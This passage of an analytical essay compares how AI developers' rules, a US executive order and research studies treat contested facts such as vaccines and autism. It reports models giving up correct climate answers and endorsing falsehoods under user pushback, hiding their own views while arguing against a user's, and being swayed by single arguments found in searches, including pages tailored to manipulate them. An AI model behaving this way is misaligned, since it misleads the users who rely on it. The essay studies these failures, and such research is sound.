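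This rule is attractive for questions of value, but it could go wrong on whether vaccines cause autism. Suppose an answer that only reports the studies seems fair to 90 percent of people who reject a link and 30 percent of those who believe in one, while an answer that gives the two views equal space seems fair to 60 percent of each group. Stray's rule would favour the second answer, although it creates false balance. A better answer might report the studies and also explain that many parents suspect vaccines because the first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get several of their shots. If 70 percent of each group thought this answer represented them fairly, the rule would favour it, because Stray asks whether people feel represented, not whether they agree. But such an answer may not exist for every question, and believers might accept only an answer that treats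 the link as plausible.

### Who can change the answer, and who checks it

A rule about evidence has little effect if others can override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority, and OpenAI kept these levels in 2026.

| Level | Who can override the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation |
| System | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model |
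| User | Developers, and users who ask explicitly |
| Guideline | Anyone, even implicitly through context |

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put both the objective point of view and the rule against lying at the user level, where developers could override them. An anti-vaccine group could therefore have built an app on OpenAI's model and told it to argue the group's case, subject to OpenAI's other rules, such as those on harm. The current version still lets developers ask for a particular perspective.

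OpenAI also promises that users of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which should include whether a vaccine is dangerous. It encourages outside developers to make the same promise but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these commitments unchanged.

Anthropic gives businesses less freedom over facts. Askell and colleagues let these businesses, called *operators*, restrict Claude to certain topics or change its even-handed treatment of politics, but don't let them have Claude give users false information that could deceive users or endanger their health. An operator could have Claude refuse to discuss vaccines, but couldn't have it tell parents that vaccines cause autism. A user may still ask for a persuasive essay arguing that they do, because the user and Claude both know that the essay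 isn't Claude's sincere opinion. Claude may add a note saying so.

OpenAI defends its levels of authority as a way to avoid imposing its own values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to let users and developers choose how a model discusses abortion or taxes, but a weaker one for letting a developer choose what a model tells parents about the results of a Danish study, because reporting those results correctly requires no moral judgement.

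Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and doesn't publish widely. Askell and colleagues' examples include advice on how to weigh search results that differ in reliability. Such advice may be sensible, and it could work much like Wikipedia's list of sources. But Wikipedia's editors argue over each entry in public, where anyone can read why they rejected a newspaper, while people outside Anthropic can't challenge a rating they can't see. Askell and colleagues do require that every guideline be explicable by the constitution's principles, which limits how far a hidden list could depart from the evidence.

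The federal agency that buys a model decides whether it complies. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results. Under the order, an agency can cancel a contract if the vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, and the vendor then pays to have the model removed.

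This arrangement avoids a single national judge of truth, which Evans and colleagues considered dangerous. It also relies mostly on documents, so a careful vendor can show how it built a model without anyone checking many answers. However, a buyer may have a stake in the answer. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, gave ChatGPT to its staff in September 2025. If an official there complained that a model contradicted the CDC's page, the same department would decide whether the complaint was justified.

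The order covers only models that agencies buy, so a vendor could add special instructions to the government's version and leave the version for other customers unchanged. But a vendor that feared losing federal work might change the model for all its customers, even if no contract required it, because maintaining two versions costs more.

China's government controls answers more directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services open to the public require providers to improve the accuracy of what their systems write and to uphold "core socialist values". If these requirements conflicted, a provider would have strong reasons to follow the official position.

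### Do vaccines cause autism?

None of the rules described here tells a model or an editor to repeat what most people believe. They differ mainly in how they treat the CDC.

| Rules | What to do about the CDC's revised page | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's due weight | Report it as one body's view, and give more space to the reviews and medical bodies that disagree | Which sources are reliable, and when an agency stops being one |
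| Claude's constitution | Contradict it if the evidence does | How strong the evidence must be |
| Model Spec | Describe it objectively, whatever the user seems to want | Whether "objectively" means choosing between the agency and the researchers |
| Executive Order 14319 | Answer truthfully, and admit uncertainty if reliable information conflicts | Whether the page is reliable information, which the buying agency decides |
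| Grok's 2025 instructions | Give it no special deference | What makes a claim "well substantiated" |

Grok's instructions could lead to either answer. The CDC is a mainstream authority, so a model told to be sceptical of such authorities might reject its new page. But the American Academy of Pediatrics and the medical journals are mainstream authorities too, and a model that discounted all of them equally would have little left to rely on except posts on X. Instructions to be sceptical give good results here only if the model examines the studies themselves rather than relying on reputation.

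An answer that fits Wikipedia's policy, the constitution and the better reading of the Model Spec might be:

> No. Large studies covering millions of children have found no link between vaccines and autism. The evidence is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Researchers have not tested every other vaccine separately, but they have tested the ingredients and schedules that people suspected, and found no link either. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has said that studies have not ruled out a link. No new research prompted that change, and most medical organisations reject it.

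Wikipedia's editors and AI models could still begin the answer differently. The editors could write a plain "no" because the best medical sources do. A model that follows the constitution has to avoid conveying more confidence than the evidence supports, and researchers have studied some vaccines less than others, so it might instead answer "There is no good evidence that they do". This is more exact, but a worried parent could hear it as doubt. Experiments on vague wording suggest that this risk is real, so it would help to add the numbers for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

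This answer also fits the executive order's truth-seeking principle, because it is truthful and clear about what researchers haven't tested. But an official who trusts the CDC's page could object that a plain "no" ignores contradictory information from a federal agency. The order doesn't define "reliable", so the vendor would have no definition to cite in reply.

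## What tests show about the beliefs models express

Written rules describe what a developer wants from a model. To find out how it answers in practice, researchers compare its answers with settled facts, opinion polls, trusted sources or records of a dispute. Each comparison has limits. An answer can match a poll and still be false, and a model's accuracy on settled facts doesn't show whose view it would follow on an open question.

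### Popular misconceptions

An early test found that language models often repeated popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Most of the models tested had learned to predict web text and had no post-training. The best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person who could look things up online.

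Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that mirrors reflect light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Pretraining rewards models for reproducing what people write, including their superstitions, and Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at this.

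The 58 percent figure understates how truthful GPT-3 was on everyday questions, because for just over half of the test, the researchers discarded any question that it consistently answered correctly. However, the scoring counted "no comment" as truthful, and only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's. Small models may have scored well partly because they said too little to be wrong, although larger models also did worse when they had to choose between prepared answers.

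Current models know far more. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answer between 88 and 96 percent of textbook questions about climate science correctly. Unlike the questions in the 2021 test, these weren't chosen to trip up a particular model, so the scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's 58 percent. Repeating the 2021 test wouldn't settle the matter either, because its questions and answers have been public for five years and a new model may have memorised them.

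### Whose survey answers a model resembles

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The researchers gave the models OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, and compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the survey respondents' answers.

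Santurkar and colleagues use the *1-Wasserstein distance*, which takes account of how far apart the options are. Suppose a survey asks how much a pesticide harms bees, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". Everyone surveyed picks "a great deal", while one model always picks "a fair amount" and another always picks "not at all". The total variation distance, which measures only the share of answers that would have to change, is 1 for both models. The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each answer would have to move, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues divide this by the largest possible distance, here 3, and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

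On most topics, the models' answers matched the US public's about as well as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Models that had learned from human ratings were further from the public than those that hadn't, and their answers had shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group only modestly improved its match with that group.

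A low score on this test isn't necessarily a fault, especially on a factual question. If 40 percent of the public and 90 percent of experts say a pesticide kills bees, a model that always says yes scores 0.4 against the public and 0.9 against the experts. One that always says no scores 0.6 against the public, so the wrong answer looks more representative of the public than the right one. A shift towards the answers of educated people could therefore mean better knowledge on some questions and a political slant on others. Santurkar and colleagues say that their questions have no correct answers and that developers shouldn't simply try to maximise the score.

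Later studies distinguished a model's own answers from what it can report about other people. In 2024, Nicole Meister and colleagues found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they imitate its members one by one. Jang and colleagues have since confirmed this. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) extends the comparison to 125 countries and to a harder question, how much support for climate action people think there is. Predictions from Meta's Llama correlated at 0.67 with the survey results and had an average bias of 4.9 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude was the most consistently accurate.

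Such predictions might help with the surprisingly popular method, which uses data on how people expect others to answer. But a correlation of 0.67 means Llama's predictions accounted for less than half of the variation between countries. An error of a few points could reverse the method's answer when the vote is close to what people predicted.

### Trusted sources and track records

In 2023, Vasilisa Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google proposed measuring *trusted source alignment*, which is how far a model agrees with trusted publishers about uncertain or controversial claims. They took claims from fact-checking articles and asked versions of Google's PaLM 2 whether each was true. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on false ones, so a model that calls everything false gets 50 percent. The smallest version scored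 close to 50 percent, while larger ones reached up to 80 percent.

Agreement with fact-checkers doesn't prove that a model defers to them, because both may have relied on the same evidence. Tests that score agreement also count a model as correct when it repeats a trusted source's error. In March 2020, for example, a model could have earned a point for repeating the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne. To separate deference from knowledge, researchers would need to test a model on claims for which it had little evidence except the source's word.

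*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compares how people and models judge the credibility of meaningless statements. In an earlier international study, people had rated vague New Age sentences attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. On a scale from 1 to 7, a sample of 301 of these people gave the physicist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Guan then gave the same sentences to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each model to answer as one of those 301 people. Four models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, and the other two rated both sources almost equally.

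When Guan rewrote the sentences with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", all six models preferred the physicist, although the new sentences were just as empty. The models seem to have judged whether the vocabulary suited the speaker. This is reasonable if it keeps them from trusting a physicist's claim about nutrition because of the physicist's reputation, but it doesn't keep them from accepting nonsense in the right jargon. It also means that the models poorly imitated the people they were meant to represent. The study used only two sentences of each kind, so other wording might give different results.

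Another of Guan's experiments tested whether models can use a track record, which Goldman considered perhaps the best evidence a novice has. The models read about a fictional village where two people forecast the river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. When the two made new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster's prediction more credence, by 15 to 41 points out of 100.

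Five of the six models also gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations of other events, such as the claim that goat pens were causing a summer fever, but almost no extra credit for blaming spirits. If the forecaster claimed to have learned the river's level from a spirit, the models gave even the natural explanations less credit. Guan never reveals what caused the fever, so the experiment can't show whether this caution made the models more accurate. The experiment also supplied the complete record of past predictions, whereas an assistant comparing two entomologists would first have to find and check those predictions itself.

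### Facts that sources dispute

On some questions, a good answer has to mention that sources disagree. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public fact database linked to Wikipedia, and checked whether four models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and letting the models reason before answering made them worse at it on balance.

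Fane and Surdeanu argue that factual questions can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities a person recognises. That is plausible for which country a contested island belongs to, since part of the dispute is about whose law applies. It is less plausible for whether a pesticide kills bees, where two sources may disagree because one of them is wrong.

A model may fail to mention a dispute because it lacks information about it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests this with 1,094 questions about 402 conflicts between sources. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date according to sources that say she was born in Skopje and according to sources that use the date of her baptism. The answers are 26 and 27 August 1910. Since the question makes clear that there are two dates, a model that gives only one has probably failed to recall the other.

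Results varied with the reason the sources conflicted. On average, 32 models gave both accounts 38.9 percent of the time when the sources had measured or estimated something differently, 30.5 percent when the sources used different definitions, and about 18 percent when the sources disagreed about timing or simply reported different things. For the last two kinds of conflict, the models gave part of the answer about 57 percent of the time.

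Reasoning raised the rate of complete answers by about 4 points on conflicts over timing, and made no significant difference on other types of conflict. Fane and Surdeanu's result was worse, perhaps because recalling two accounts is a different task from including both in an answer. A model that reasons about a disputed claim may conclude that one answer is right and omit the other.

Poor memory can't be the whole explanation. *WikiContradict*, a test from 2024, contains 253 contradictions that people found in Wikipedia. All the models tested struggled to write an answer that reflected the conflict, even when they were given both passages. Those models are now out of date, but the test is still useful for checking assistants that search the web, because they often find pages that contradict each other.

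Training a model to mention more disputes could easily create false balance. If a test contains only disputed claims, a model that labels every claim disputed gets a perfect score. A better test would include settled claims that have a few determined opponents, such as the claim that HIV causes AIDS, and penalize models for presenting these as open. It would also check whether the model's answer identifies which account has more support. A footnote would be enough to cover the dispute over Mother Teresa's birth date.

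Models also disagree with one another. The fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims submitted by its users, and reports in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the models disagreed on 63 percent. One dissenting model out of five may be enough to count as disagreement. If each model independently gave the usual verdict 82 percent of the time, all five would agree on only about 37 percent of claims, because 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37. The disagreement rate may also be high because users tend to submit claims they find hard to judge. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it benefits if people believe that one model isn't enough.

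Still, when models give incompatible verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so comparing models does reveal some mistakes. Its usefulness depends on whether the models also disagree when most of them are wrong, which counting disagreements can't show.

### Arguments a model finds while searching

An assistant that searches the web may change its answer because of what it finds. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested five models on 107 debates from a website run by *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, such as whether historic statues should come down. They tested four other models on the ten most divisive debates. They first asked each question without arguments, then added arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

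A single argument sometimes changed a model's position. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, its answers were negative every time. When it was also given one argument in the law's favour, they were negative only 6.7 percent of the time. Eight of the nine models shifted their answers by more than 50 percentage points in at least one debate when one contrary argument was added.

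These are the extreme cases. The study's overall score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when arguments reverse a model's usual position. A model that always started firmly on one side and switched whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score about 33. The highest score was 10.6, for xAI's Grok 3 on the divisive debates, and no model scored above 7.2 on the full set, so the models kept their original position in many cases. On 21 of the debates, the five models tested on the full set all gave the same answer at least 90 percent of the time when they had read no arguments.

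Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a side, including 83 percent of the time on gun control. But the refusals stopped when the prompt included arguments, even if they were evenly balanced. Testing an assistant only on questions without arguments could therefore give a misleading picture of how it behaves after a search, which can add arguments to the prompt.

Triedman and Shmatikov chose debates they regard as matters of opinion, so their results don't show how often a web page can make a model abandon a correct factual answer. A good new field trial should change a model's estimate, but another copy of an old report should not. A test for factual questions could give a model ten copies of one report and, separately, ten independent reports, and compare how much its answer changes. As the researchers warn, anyone who controls an authoritative-looking page has a reason to tailor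 it to the models that will read it.

### Users who disagree

A model can also agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of the facts, which researchers call *sycophancy*. UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London tested for it in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the UN climate conference in November 2026.

Global Issues describes a test of 15 models in which a challenger disputed their correct answers in stages. The challenger first disagreed, then claimed to be an expert, and then cited invented evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some models even agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that every model eventually endorsed false statements.

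Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so after the first objection. If the fall in accuracy means that about a third of the correct answers changed, then the first objection changed about a quarter of all correct answers, not eight in ten. That is still a serious weakness, because the first objection contained no evidence.

Some loss of confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a model gives its answer a 95 percent chance of being right, and users object to 60 percent of its wrong answers and 30 percent of its right ones. An objection then halves the odds that the answer is right, from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, or a chance of about 90 percent. The model should consider the user's reason and perhaps check a source, but it shouldn't reverse its answer. The stage with invented evidence is a harder test, because a model that can't look up a study can't be certain that the study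 doesn't exist. Even a real study, though, couldn't overturn the evidence for carbon dioxide's role by itself.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would have passed. Users need a model that keeps its right answers and gives up its wrong ones, so a test should also challenge wrong answers with good evidence. It should also repeat the question neutrally, because some models may change an answer just from being asked again. Guan did this in part of the study of trust, and it moved the models' ratings by at most 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

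The kind of pressure matters too. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested four kinds of pressure in six languages, on questions that included some from TruthfulQA. In five of six comparisons, the most effective kind worked significantly better than the second most effective. The best remedy also differed between models, so an instruction that helps one model may not help another.

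The UNESCO report found that accuracy differed between languages even without pressure. The five models, tested in 13 languages, averaged 88.6 percent correct in English, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. They therefore gave nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English. The smaller amount of Swahili text for models to learn from is a simpler explanation than any difference in what Swahili speakers believe about the climate.

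When a model sides with a user, it hasn't necessarily abandoned a correct answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 220 questions that have none, including 50 on public policy. They first made each model choose a side, and later asked it to advise a user who leaned one way or the other. On the policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly sided with the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to argue for the side it had chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies.

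The most compliant model, Ministral, followed the user's political lean almost perfectly. But when Pradhan and colleagues examined its internal activity, they could still identify the side it had chosen earlier with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. If the same is true of facts, a model that wrongly agrees with a user about carbon dioxide may still contain the correct answer, and better training could bring it out. This is a guess, because the study didn't test facts.

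The models rarely disclosed their preferences to users. When a user described a hypothetical decision and the model criticised the side the user favoured, 85 percent of the replies didn't state the model's own view. The equivalent on a factual question would be an answer that lists only the arguments against a user's belief without stating that the model considers it false. The user could challenge a direct statement more easily.

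Models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise what a user believes. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes research in *Nature Machine Intelligence* which found that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs. If a beekeeper asks a model to summarise her view of a pesticide, it should describe her view accurately even if she is wrong, and it can then correct her. A model that confuses what a user believes with what is true will also have trouble reporting what the public or the experts believe.

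### Thin evidence and the range of claims

Sometimes the right answer to a question is that nobody knows. In 2025, Christopher Polzak and colleagues tested whether models recognise this in medicine. They took findings from 100 systematic reviews, in which experts collect and assess all the studies on a question, and compared them with the conclusions 24 models drew from the same studies. The models tended to be overconfident, and none was as sceptical of low-quality studies as the human reviewers. Reasoning didn't necessarily help, and larger models weren't consistently better.

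In 2000, an assistant with this weakness might have repeated the official advice on infants and peanuts without mentioning that no trial had tested it. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But judging evidence remains harder for models than recalling facts. In the UNESCO tests, the strongest models correctly judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim only 71 to 77 percent of the time. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models were right an average of 33.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

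Models may also present a narrower range of information than a user would find alone. In 2025, Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 phrasings taken from real conversations. They split the replies into factual claims and measured how varied the claims were. Nearly all the models produced less varied claims than a basic web search. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, while newer models and those that could retrieve documents did better.

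The study measured how varied the claims were, not how many were true, and less variety can make an answer better. A web search for the shape of the Earth turns up flat-Earth pages, for example, and an assistant improves the answer by leaving them out. A narrow range does more harm on a question such as the origin of COVID-19, where failing to mention the missing animal samples or the laboratories' safety problems would hide evidence that the user needs. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking specialists to list the facts that a good answer must contain, then counting how many the model includes.

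### Comparing a model with experts and the public at once

None of the studies described here compared a model with both experts and the public on the same factual questions. Some of the data for such a comparison exist. Pew asked US adults and AAAS scientists about the same 13 issues, and Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public about AI consciousness. Here is how four possible models would score on the bee question, using total variation distance.

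| How often the model says yes | Distance from the public (40% yes) | Distance from the experts (90% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 40 percent of the time | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Current assistants nearly always give the same answer to the same question, so most would fall in the first or last row. A single question therefore reveals little about whom a model follows. Researchers would need to ask many questions on which most experts disagree with most of the public, and count how often the model's answers match each group's. They should also ask each model to estimate what both groups believe. If a model estimates that most people accept human-caused climate change, and gives the same answer itself, it might be following the public or the experts.

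A model that always agreed with the experts might be repeating their views or weighing the evidence itself, because the experts are usually right. Researchers can tell which only from questions the experts got wrong. The mathematical problems that AI settled in the autumn of 2026 are a good source of such questions. Researchers could ask models whose training ended before then how likely the Exponential Time Hypothesis was to be true, and do the same for other problems on which specialists had recorded their beliefs. A model that weighed the evidence better than the specialists would get a lower Brier score across the whole set than one that repeated their views, including their mistakes.

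Few members of the public have an opinion about such problems, so a comparison that includes the public would need forecasts on more ordinary questions.
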